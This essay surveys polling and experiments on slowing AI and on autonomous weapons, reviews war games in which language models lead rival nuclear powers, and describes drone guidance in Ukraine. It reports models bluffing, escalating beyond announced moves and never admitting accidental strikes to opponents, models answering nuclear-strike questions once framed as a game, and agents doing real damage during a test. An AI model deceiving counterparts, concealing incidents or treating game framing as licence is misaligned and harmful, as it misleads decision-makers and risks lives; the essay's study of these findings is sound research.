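| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing down would be a good thing: 55% | A bad thing: 13% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pause the development of advanced AI: 48% | Continue it: 31% |

Reuters and Ipsos asked the same people two of these questions, and 73 per cent gave the cautious answer to one and 55 per cent to the other. Putting safety first is easy when the question doesn't mention giving anything up. Interfax headlined its report on the AP-NORC result *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* ("Most Americans favour slowing the development of AI"), although respondents had said only that AI was developing too fast, which someone can believe without wanting a law to slow it.

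Respondents who chose a pause in the Public First poll also had to agree that AI is already good enough, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Someone who wanted medical AI to improve, but more slowly, had no suitable answer. This may be why the pause got less support than the other cautious answers.

Faster development was the less popular option in every poll, though the margin was narrowest among Donald Trump's voters. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that in the Public First poll, 44 per cent of them wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted development to continue. Almost half of them thought the United States should keep up with other countries in AI even if that meant taking risks. In the AP-NORC poll, 63 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats worried about losing the AI race.

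Public First asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain the same questions. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. Majorities in several of the countries surveyed would accept falling behind if that made AI development safer and more responsible.

The September polls followed a summer of alarming news, and 69 per cent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the calls for a slowdown. Some of the support may fade as news coverage declines. But Quinnipiac University (2026) had already found more concern than excitement about AI in March, and Gallup's 80 per cent figure is from the year before. Neither American party has gained much from public concern about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

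The public also seems more worried about extinction than researchers are. In the Public First poll, 17 per cent of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk substantial and 26 per cent called it moderate. These answers can't be compared directly with researchers' answers, because one person may use "moderate" for a 2 per cent chance and another for a 40 per cent chance.

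### Weapons that another country builds first

Gallup's 2025 survey also covered autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing them and 39 per cent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, opposition fell to 32 per cent and support rose to 53 per cent. The headline of Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) names China, but Gallup's account refers only to "other nations", and naming China in the question might have changed the result. Since other countries already develop such weapons, the 53 per cent figure is probably the better guide to what Americans would accept today.

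The same public seems to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, respondents read a briefing and arguments from both sides before answering. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats then wanted the United States to work for a treaty against these weapons.

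The two results are compatible. Many Americans may prefer that nobody has autonomous weapons but want their own army to have them if others do. These preferences only partly match Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, because the two results come from different respondents and most voters never read a balanced briefing. But a politician who cites only the Gallup result as proof that Americans want autonomous weapons leaves out that they might accept giving them up if a rival did too.

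### Six military uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers a wider range of military AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

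| Role of AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes from current combat information | Suggests ways to attack during combat, using live data |
| Fully autonomous | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Runs a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention" |

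Some of the labels are debatable. An army that finds supply routes in satellite images may well bomb the trucks on them, so that use isn't clearly non-lethal. Suggesting ways to attack also looks much like decision support.

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and they rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was wider in Europe than in China and Taiwan. The autonomous lethal system fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where its mean was 3.89. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, probably by mistake, since the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Its claim that all six uses scored above the midpoint in every country is therefore wrong, but people on average did mildly accept most of the uses.

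Jungherr and colleagues combined the six ratings into one score for support of military AI and estimated how it varied with people's other opinions. Seeing AI as beneficial had by far the largest coefficient, 0.45. If two people in the same country differ by one point on seeing AI as beneficial but match on everything else in the model, the one who sees AI as more beneficial is predicted to rate military AI 0.45 points higher on the 7-point scale. For a four-point difference, the predicted gap is 1.8 points, enough to separate mild disapproval from clear support.

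Hawkishness, meaning willingness to accept the use of military force, had a coefficient of 0.17, so the same four-point difference would change the rating by about 0.7 points.

Principled opposition to lethal autonomy, measured by agreement with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, was almost unrelated to the combined score (−0.01). It went with slightly more support for the non-lethal uses and less for the lethal ones, which nearly cancelled out. When Jungherr and colleagues looked at the fully autonomous lethal system alone, the link was clearly negative (−0.17). Because they rescaled the measures for that analysis, this figure should be compared with the rescaled 0.74 for seeing AI as beneficial, not with the 0.45. They had not planned the analysis in advance, but the result suggests that persuading people that lethal autonomous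 weapons are immoral may not turn them against using AI to read satellite images.

The researchers had predicted that people who see AI as risky would support military AI less, but they supported it slightly more (coefficient 0.10). One explanation is the security dilemma, in which people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect rivals to use it. This fits Gallup's finding about weapons that others build first. The other explanation is that people who consider AI very important see both large benefits and large risks in it, so a high risk score may partly measure how important they think AI is.

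The survey can't show which explanation is right. Another possibility is that some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire. That habit could also explain why confidence in international rules went with more support for military AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The finding about risk doesn't show that people who fear extinction want military AI, because only one of the four risk questions was about existential threats. The others covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and the manipulation of voters.

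Because Ipsos questioned people only once, the data can't show that liking civilian AI makes anyone accept military AI. A general trust in technology could explain both opinions. The question about autonomous lethal AI described a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met stronger principled opposition.

Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI slightly more. The sample did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where many people have lived close to a war in which armies use these systems.

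## Experiments on what changes opinion about autonomous weapons

The nine-country survey could not show whether liking AI makes people accept it in war. A survey experiment can test what changes an opinion because researchers randomly assign the description each respondent reads. Suppose 500 people read about an autonomous drone and another 500 read the same text plus one sentence saying that an enemy already has such drones. Random assignment spreads hawks, pacifists and film fans about evenly between the groups. If 40 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second support buying the drone, the added sentence is the likely reason. The margin of error on that ten-point gap would be about six points.

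A poll that asks the same people both questions is weaker evidence, because someone who has just opposed a weapon may take a follow-up question about other countries as a hint to reconsider. This may explain part of the rise in support to 53 per cent in Gallup's 2025 poll when respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had the weapons first. Axios reports that strong support roughly doubled, to 25 per cent.

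### Rivals and soldiers' lives

*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports an early experiment. Some respondents answered a question without added information, while others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so his percentages may not match those of the whole country.

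Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 poll had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, criticised Horowitz's experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She reports that 48 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons when asked the plain question, 38 per cent were in favour and 15 per cent were unsure. She objects that the other descriptions were all favourable, and that none mentioned a weapon malfunctioning or slaughtering civilians. She also says that half the respondents remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable descriptions. But that is slightly more than the 48 per cent who opposed the weapons without them, so the two figures probably measure different things.

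Horowitz replies that the public already opposed the weapons, so the informative test was whether anything would reduce the opposition. He suspects that bad news would have increased it. His experiment shows that opposition can fall, but it doesn't show where opinion would settle after a debate in which both sides made their case.

Horowitz and Carpenter also disagree about international law. The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of the public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate it. Horowitz thinks it is too early to conclude this from opinions that depend so much on context. Carpenter replies that a conscience is meant to restrain people when breaking a rule would be useful. An opinion that changes after a sentence or two is poor evidence of a settled conscience, whether it is opposition to the weapons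 or support gained in this way.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals were already developing them. The researchers attribute this to concern for security. But support also rose when respondents learned that allies were developing the weapons, and an ally's weapons pose little threat. Some respondents may have taken other countries' development of the weapons as a sign that they are acceptable.

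Horowitz overstated the effect of rivals when he said, in a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. About a third of Gallup's respondents still opposed the weapons when they imagined that other nations had them.

The claim that a rival will build the weapon anyway therefore seems to persuade people, which helps explain why advocates of faster development use it so often. But a persuasive argument can be false, as the claim of a Soviet missile lead was in 1960. Respondents in an experiment are told as fact that the rival has a programme, whereas voters hear about it from officials and companies that may gain from exaggerating it.

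The argument from foreign competition also does not persuade people to reject limits on military AI, which accelerationists who oppose all restrictions need it to do. *AI on the Battlefield?* found that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit military AI. This fits the polls in which most Americans accepted autonomous weapons if others had them but also wanted a treaty against them.

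### Fewer mistakes

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the most detailed experiment. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a United Nations force fighting the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one whose software did. Respondents said which drone they preferred. Four groups received different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

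The researchers reported the differences as odds ratios. If 7 people in 100 choose the autonomous drone and 93 choose the piloted one, the odds are 7/93, or about 0.075. Doubling the odds gives 0.15, which means about 13 people in 100 choose the autonomous drone. The 7 per cent in the table is a reported share, and the other percentages are rough conversions from the odds ratios.

| Risk to civilians, as described | Odds compared with the row above | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
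|---|---|---|
| No information | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times as high | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times as high | about 60% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times as high (not statistically significant) | about 65% |

A modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority in favour of the autonomous drone into a majority, but a larger advantage added little support. Many people apparently start out believing that software makes more mistakes than a human pilot. When another 300 Americans estimated the risks for themselves, they put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Yet people who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer a human pilot, so accuracy can't be their only concern.

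The preference question did not let respondents reject both drones, so some might have chosen the autonomous one only because a strike seemed certain and it would kill fewer civilians. The 60 per cent is therefore not comparable with Gallup's 53 per cent, which came from a question about whether to develop autonomous weapons at all.

Even so, the result should worry campaigners who rely mainly on the argument that machines make mistakes, because much of the public might accept an autonomous weapon if tests showed that it hit fewer civilians. The result should also make advocates of these weapons careful about what they claim. Respondents were told that data from previous operations had established the risks, but an army that wants to use such a weapon would have to produce those data.

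A fifth group learned that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings. Its members were not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who learned only that the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were neither more nor less likely than other respondents to support using one. Robert Sparrow's argument about blame may still be right, but the concern it raises seems to have little influence on what people choose. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative American sample that varied how much a system does by itself and measured how much people blame the drone's operator when a mistake kills civilians.

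### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

A belief that machines should never kill people is harder to study by experiment because researchers can't assign it to anyone. *Algorithmic Aversion?* surveyed 836 of its respondents again a month after the drone experiment, asking whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans" and whether a machine that carried out executions would violate prisoners' dignity. People more concerned about dignity were somewhat more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, but the paper calls the evidence limited, and it shows only a correlation.

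In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) classify people's views on autonomous weapons by whether they are moral convictions and whether they depend on what the weapon is or what it does. Two people may both feel strongly that autonomous weapons are immoral, one because a machine would decide who dies and the other because it would kill too many civilians. Evidence that the weapon spares civilians could change only the second person's mind. Two surveys showed that moral conviction is common, that opponents have different reasons, and that some attitudes depend on results, especially the protection of civilians.

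An earlier draft, Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally Opposed?* (2020), calls the two studies survey experiments. But the main findings describe how people reason rather than the effect of changing a description, so they shouldn't count as proof that better results would persuade people. The evidence for that comes from the drone experiment.

### Killer robots in films

Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes blame opposition on films such as *The Terminator*, and on campaigners who call the weapons "killer robots". Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results in Good Authority, a political science publication. Half the respondents were asked which science-fiction films and series they had seen, and then for their opinion of autonomous weapons. The other half answered these questions in the reverse order. The experiment also varied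 whether the opinion question used the term "killer robots".

Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The experiment randomised the reminder but not how much science fiction people had seen, so it can't show whether films make people oppose the weapons or whether people who worry about the weapons enjoy films about them.

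Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose autonomous weapons mainly because of legitimate fears, not scaremongering. The experiment supports part of this conclusion, since campaigners evidently don't create opposition just by saying "killer robots". But nearly everyone in the sample had grown up with stories about murderous machines. A short list of films was unlikely to add much to the influence of those stories, and a questionnaire can't remove it.

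### Other countries, soldiers and real decisions

Most of the experiments used American civilians. For *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues also recruited people in Brazil, Germany and China, and registered their plan in advance. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which counts against the suspicion that the Boko Haram scenario had inflated support. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

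Soldiers may judge autonomous weapons differently because they would have to fight beside them. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a poll in which military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. Because this was a poll rather than an experiment, it can't show whether military service causes the difference. It also predates the war in Ukraine, where drones have changed what many soldiers expect of a battlefield. Still, it is evidence against the idea that soldiers will welcome any machine that might face danger in their place.

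The experiments measure opinions within minutes of a message. The drone researchers also showed respondents a short text afterwards to counteract any influence of the scenario, which is good practice but makes it harder to learn how long that influence would have lasted. In a real campaign, voters would hear the message many times, along with replies to it, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in the experiments.

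Survey respondents also face no consequences for their answers. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment that partly addresses this. It measures how much better autonomous weapons or AI judges would have to become before people supported them. It includes a donation task with real incentives, though a donation is a much smaller commitment than voting for a war or sending a relative to fight in one.

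### Talk of a race and support for safety rules

People who want to pace AI development often fear that talk of a race with China makes voters stop supporting safety rules. An inexpensive survey experiment could test this by giving everyone a neutral description of AI, adding a paragraph about the race for half of them, and asking everyone whether companies should have to pass safety tests. Such experiments are hard to find, and the closest ones don't settle the question.

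*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents judged packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, whatever the AI was for. They also preferred government to private authority and international to national rules. In China the preference for safety was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The experiment did not vary the description of foreign competition, so it can't show whether the preference for safety would hold after a warning about a foreign rival.

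*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment that GovAI, a research group on AI governance, published in 2019. All the American respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three messages: that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, that the race could cause a catastrophic war (with a quotation from Elon Musk), or the same warning about war with an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking. All respondents were asked whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI. They were also asked whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, possibly through common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

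The message about staying ahead changed little. Only the warning with Musk's words had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The warning with Hawking's words did not, which is a reason for caution about the Musk result. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

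The failure of the "stay ahead" message is weak evidence that race rhetoric doesn't turn people against safety standards. The comparison group had read that a race was beginning too, so the experiment can't show the effect of that news alone. Many respondents may also have already believed that China was strong. A separate question asked each respondent to rate AI research in either China or the United States, chosen at random. Of those asked about China, 52 per cent rated its research above average or best in the world, compared with 46 per cent of those asked about the United States.

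Americans did not treat investment and cooperation as opposites in 2019, since their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found a similar mixture in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a more recent survey of 2,000 adults that was not an experiment. In it, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 78 per cent did the same for monitoring the most capable systems. When asked whom they would trust most to run such systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more often than any other answer. More than half of those who did name an arrangement chose a multinational or a public-private partnership.

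People who cared more about American leadership were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", with odds about 18 per cent higher for each extra point on the ten-point scale. People who worried more about Chinese dominance trusted the US government and private firms more, but did not trust a multinational partnership significantly less. A politician's speech that made voters more afraid of China might still have a different effect, because the people it alarmed may differ from those who were already worried.

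## War games with human players and AI models

Unlike survey respondents, players in a war game act for governments or companies and respond to each other's choices. War games therefore offer some evidence on whether faster military AI deters rivals or makes escalation more likely. The evidence is indirect, because none of the games below compares a state that adopted AI quickly with one that adopted it slowly. In some of them, AI models make a government's decisions during a crisis, and in others, people act out a race to build advanced AI.

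### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented countries. All five escalated early on, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had language models and national-security experts play through a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they took little account of differences between opponents.

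Later models play with more skill. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. The models kept track of their opponents, often predicted their moves well, and bluffed. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level moves. Payne had no human players, so his games can't show whether these models are more aggressive than people.

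### A crisis in seven turns

Payne gave the models descriptions of 30 options but hid the numerical value of each. Complete surrender is −95, a return to the starting positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, a limited nuclear strike is 450, a threat to destroy major cities is 850 and full nuclear war is 1,000.

On every turn, each player assesses the situation, predicts the other's move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Neither sees the other's action until both have chosen. Territory then shifts towards the side that escalated more, by an amount that grows with the gap between the two actions. A player wins outright if the territorial balance reaches 5 in its favour. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end wins.

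In one game Claude played both sides. Alpha, a rising power, had more nuclear weapons, while Beta, the established power, had a larger army.

- Turn 1: Alpha decided to act boldly, because the scenario had warned that this opportunity might not come again.
- Turn 4: The crisis reached the use of nuclear weapons.
- Turn 5: Beta was ahead by 3.95 and close to winning. Alpha concluded that it could not win a purely conventional contest.
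- Turn 6: One player, apparently Alpha, noted that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation. It threatened to destroy cities anyway.
- Turn 7: Alpha chose the threat to destroy cities (850), and Beta chose a lesser nuclear threat (350). Alpha had outclimbed Beta by 500 points, and the balance reached 5 in its favour.

Alpha's win depended on an earlier nuclear strike. Under Payne's rules, a threat to destroy cities counts as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon. Without that strike, Alpha's last move would have scored the same as Beta's and gained nothing.

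The scoring also rewards escalation more generally. A player who de-escalates while the other escalates loses territory, and civilian deaths don't affect the score. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But a concession would have lost territory, and territory decides the winner, so the models may simply have been playing to win.

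### Nuclear use, deadlines and threats

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side chose a nuclear strike or something higher on the ladder. A threat alone can count towards that figure, because the ladder places threats to destroy cities above actual limited strikes. Such choices were a small share of all choices. One of Payne's tables lists 28 that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had also made one on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11 per cent.

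| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Games in which it reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, under a rule that gives each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended.

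Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. With one, it reached 450 or more in every game and won three quarters of them. In a scenario about the survival of its government, it had often threatened stronger action than it took. On turn 18 of 20, it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On turn 19, Gemini dismissed its warnings as a bluff, and GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets. An accident then turned the strikes into full nuclear war.

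The games with deadlines used different scenarios, some about national survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mineral rights that had a 15-turn limit. Payne adds that it held back in earlier rounds of a scenario about a feared first strike, when nobody enforced the deadline. A ministry that tested such a model only in crises without deadlines could therefore badly misjudge it.

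Advocates of deterrence can point to GPT-5.2's defeats. In the games without deadlines, it had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, but they came to predict that it would not use them and took its territory. When it played against itself, however, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Restraint kept the peace only when both players were restrained, much as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

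Opponents seldom backed down after threats. They de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves, which include threats, and after four of the 28 moves at 450 or above. This is only weak evidence against the claim that a visible willingness to escalate keeps rivals in check. The scoring gave opponents a reason to ignore threats, and the effect of threats cannot be judged without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves.

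The results on accidents are more worrying and depend less on the scoring. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The model responsible was always told privately that its move had been a mistake, and the prompt asked it to consider saying so. None ever told its opponent, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. A channel for reporting AI incidents, like the one Washington announced in September 2026, can help only if someone reports the incident.

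### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI replaced the long game with single multiple-choice questions. They asked eight models what a state should do in 151 situations. They put each version of a question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the situations, the model had to decide how far to escalate in a crisis.

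Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The low rate of nuclear use may reflect the format, because a model answering a single question is not trying to regain lost territory or meet a deadline.

The models' answers were also unstable. For 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, a model gave the same answer all five times. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Two officers who asked such a model the same question minutes apart might therefore get different advice, one to make a nuclear threat and the other to offer talks. Consistency would not make the advice safe, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most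 often.

The models' answers to questions about arms control depended heavily on the options available. Two models refused to cooperate with an agreement about 70 per cent of the time. But when Jensen and his co-authors repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Payne's models, which never made a concession, also had to choose from a fixed list.

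### How much the prompt decides

Some of Payne's scenarios push the players towards nuclear war. In one, the instructions say that success requires "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". He replies that models with the same instructions behaved very differently, and that each kept its style whichever country it led. These differences show that the prompt did not determine everything, but the same wording could still have made all three models more aggressive.

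Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding to neutral scenarios that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The combined share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by 8 percentage points in DeepSeek's answers and by about 4 points in those of GPT-5.2 and GLM, a Chinese model. The other five models' answers did not change significantly. The country a model was advising mattered more than the wording. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since the models often cited the policies of the state they were advising.

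Other games showed stronger effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a game about Greenland's sovereignty in which all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion. The game's measure of escalation includes harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result is weak evidence about war. Jensen and his co-authors report from another study that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

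Sceptics are therefore right that no single percentage describes how likely a model is to escalate. But this is a poor defence of using the models in a crisis. If two sentences in the instructions can change a model's advice, whoever writes the instructions can influence that advice, and the writer may be a contractor whom the president has never met.

### People in a race to advanced AI

Most of the games with human players are about whether states and companies would stop racing. In Intelligence Rising, four teams typically play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, as Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

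People who have run the game report that players often reach international agreements but struggle to make them hold, and that hackers' theft and sabotage play a large part. In one race game, China's player invested heavily in secret operations from the start and gained a strong advantage in hacking. The American side worked for an agreement for six game years before all the major players agreed to stop most research into stronger AI. Their first agreement had no arbiter and left out companies that nobody was playing. So cooperation can happen even after one side has secretly gained an advantage, but six years is far longer than the six to 12 months within which Dario Amodei fears a disaster.

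A player in another exercise, designed by the AI Futures Project, described two sessions. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried one, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed this to China having much less leverage. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they fit race models in which restraint depends on what the leading state wants.

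The research organisation RAND works more with officials. Girven, a member of its team, counts 52 two-hour sessions in about a year with policymakers, researchers and people from industry, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions in which players sat as a mock committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten more, in which 119 people dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. These players all advised the US government, so the sessions can show how American officials might argue under pressure but not whether a rival would keep an agreement.

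A fair objection to these games is that many players share the designers' views. Intelligence Rising is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it probably attracts people who already worry about it. A game's premise can also determine much of its outcome. The players described in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* started from a forecast that superhuman AI would arrive by the end of 2027, so their game couldn't test whether it would. The officials in RAND's games are a better sample of the people who would handle a real crisis, though they too must accept the crisis they are given. A useful check would be to run the same race with players who think the danger is exaggerated and see whether they still sign an agreement.

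### Games and real authority

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) provides some evidence that a language model may treat an imaginary war as fiction. Several of the nine models tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game about a made-up resource called "oranium". A general who asked plainly might therefore get a refusal instead of the advice one would expect from the games.

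But armies run exercises all the time, and an officer could get past the refusal just by calling the question a game. A system taking a test can also do real damage, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Armies already use AI as a player in war games. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had defence attachés from NATO countries play through an Arctic crisis against an adversary run by an off-the-shelf AI system. The institute's stated aim was to find out whether such a system could credibly imitate a state (*Playing the Adversary*, 2026). If the imitation escalates more readily than the real government would, officers who train against it may learn to expect attacks that aren't coming.

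No army is known to have given a chatbot the power to start a war, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These facts are the best reason not to read the games as forecasts. Jensen and colleagues accept this argument but point out that a model can still shape the assessments and options that reach a leader. For example, a president may keep control by rejecting a nuclear threat that the software proposed, but still spend ten of the twenty minutes he has to decide discussing it.

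Games between AI models can't show whether such advice changes what people decide. To find out, researchers could give an AI adviser to half the teams of officers in a crisis game and compare how often the two groups escalate. Jensen and his co-authors recommend studying people and models together in this way. If the advised teams escalated less because they understood the situation sooner, that would support faster adoption, whatever the models do when they play alone.

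## Military AI in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In three recent wars, officers have had to decide how far to rely on AI when lives were at stake. Ukraine and Russia use it mostly to guide drones to their targets, while Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used it mostly to help choose what to attack. Almost all the figures come from the warring parties, their suppliers or unnamed officials, who may want the systems to look better or worse than they are.

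### Guided drones in Ukraine

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, so a defender can stop the drone by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is close to the jammer and so low that hills or trees block the signal. Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* points out that Ukraine has a strong incentive to let drones do more by themselves, because a remotely controlled drone is useless once the enemy cuts its communications.

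The Bumblebee has last-stage guidance, software that steers the drone into the target the pilot selected even if the radio link fails. Ukraine jams Russian drones too, so Russia has the same incentive to build drones that can keep working without a radio link. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets on its own. Because the V2U is an enemy weapon, the agency may have overstated its abilities.

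Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit without the guidance and 1.3 with it. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800.

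This is the best evidence from any of the three wars that adopting AI quickly brings a military advantage, but it does not come from a controlled trial. Pilots may save their guided drones for clear days and large vehicles, when hits are easier anyway. Transformer reports that drones like the Bumblebee are still less accurate than skilled pilots. Both findings can be true, because software that is less accurate than a skilled pilot with a clear picture can still do far better than that pilot when the screen goes blank.

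Jamming also doesn't make autonomy inevitable. Both armies now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which carries video and commands and can't be jammed. The cable is heavy and can snag, but the pilot stays in control until impact.

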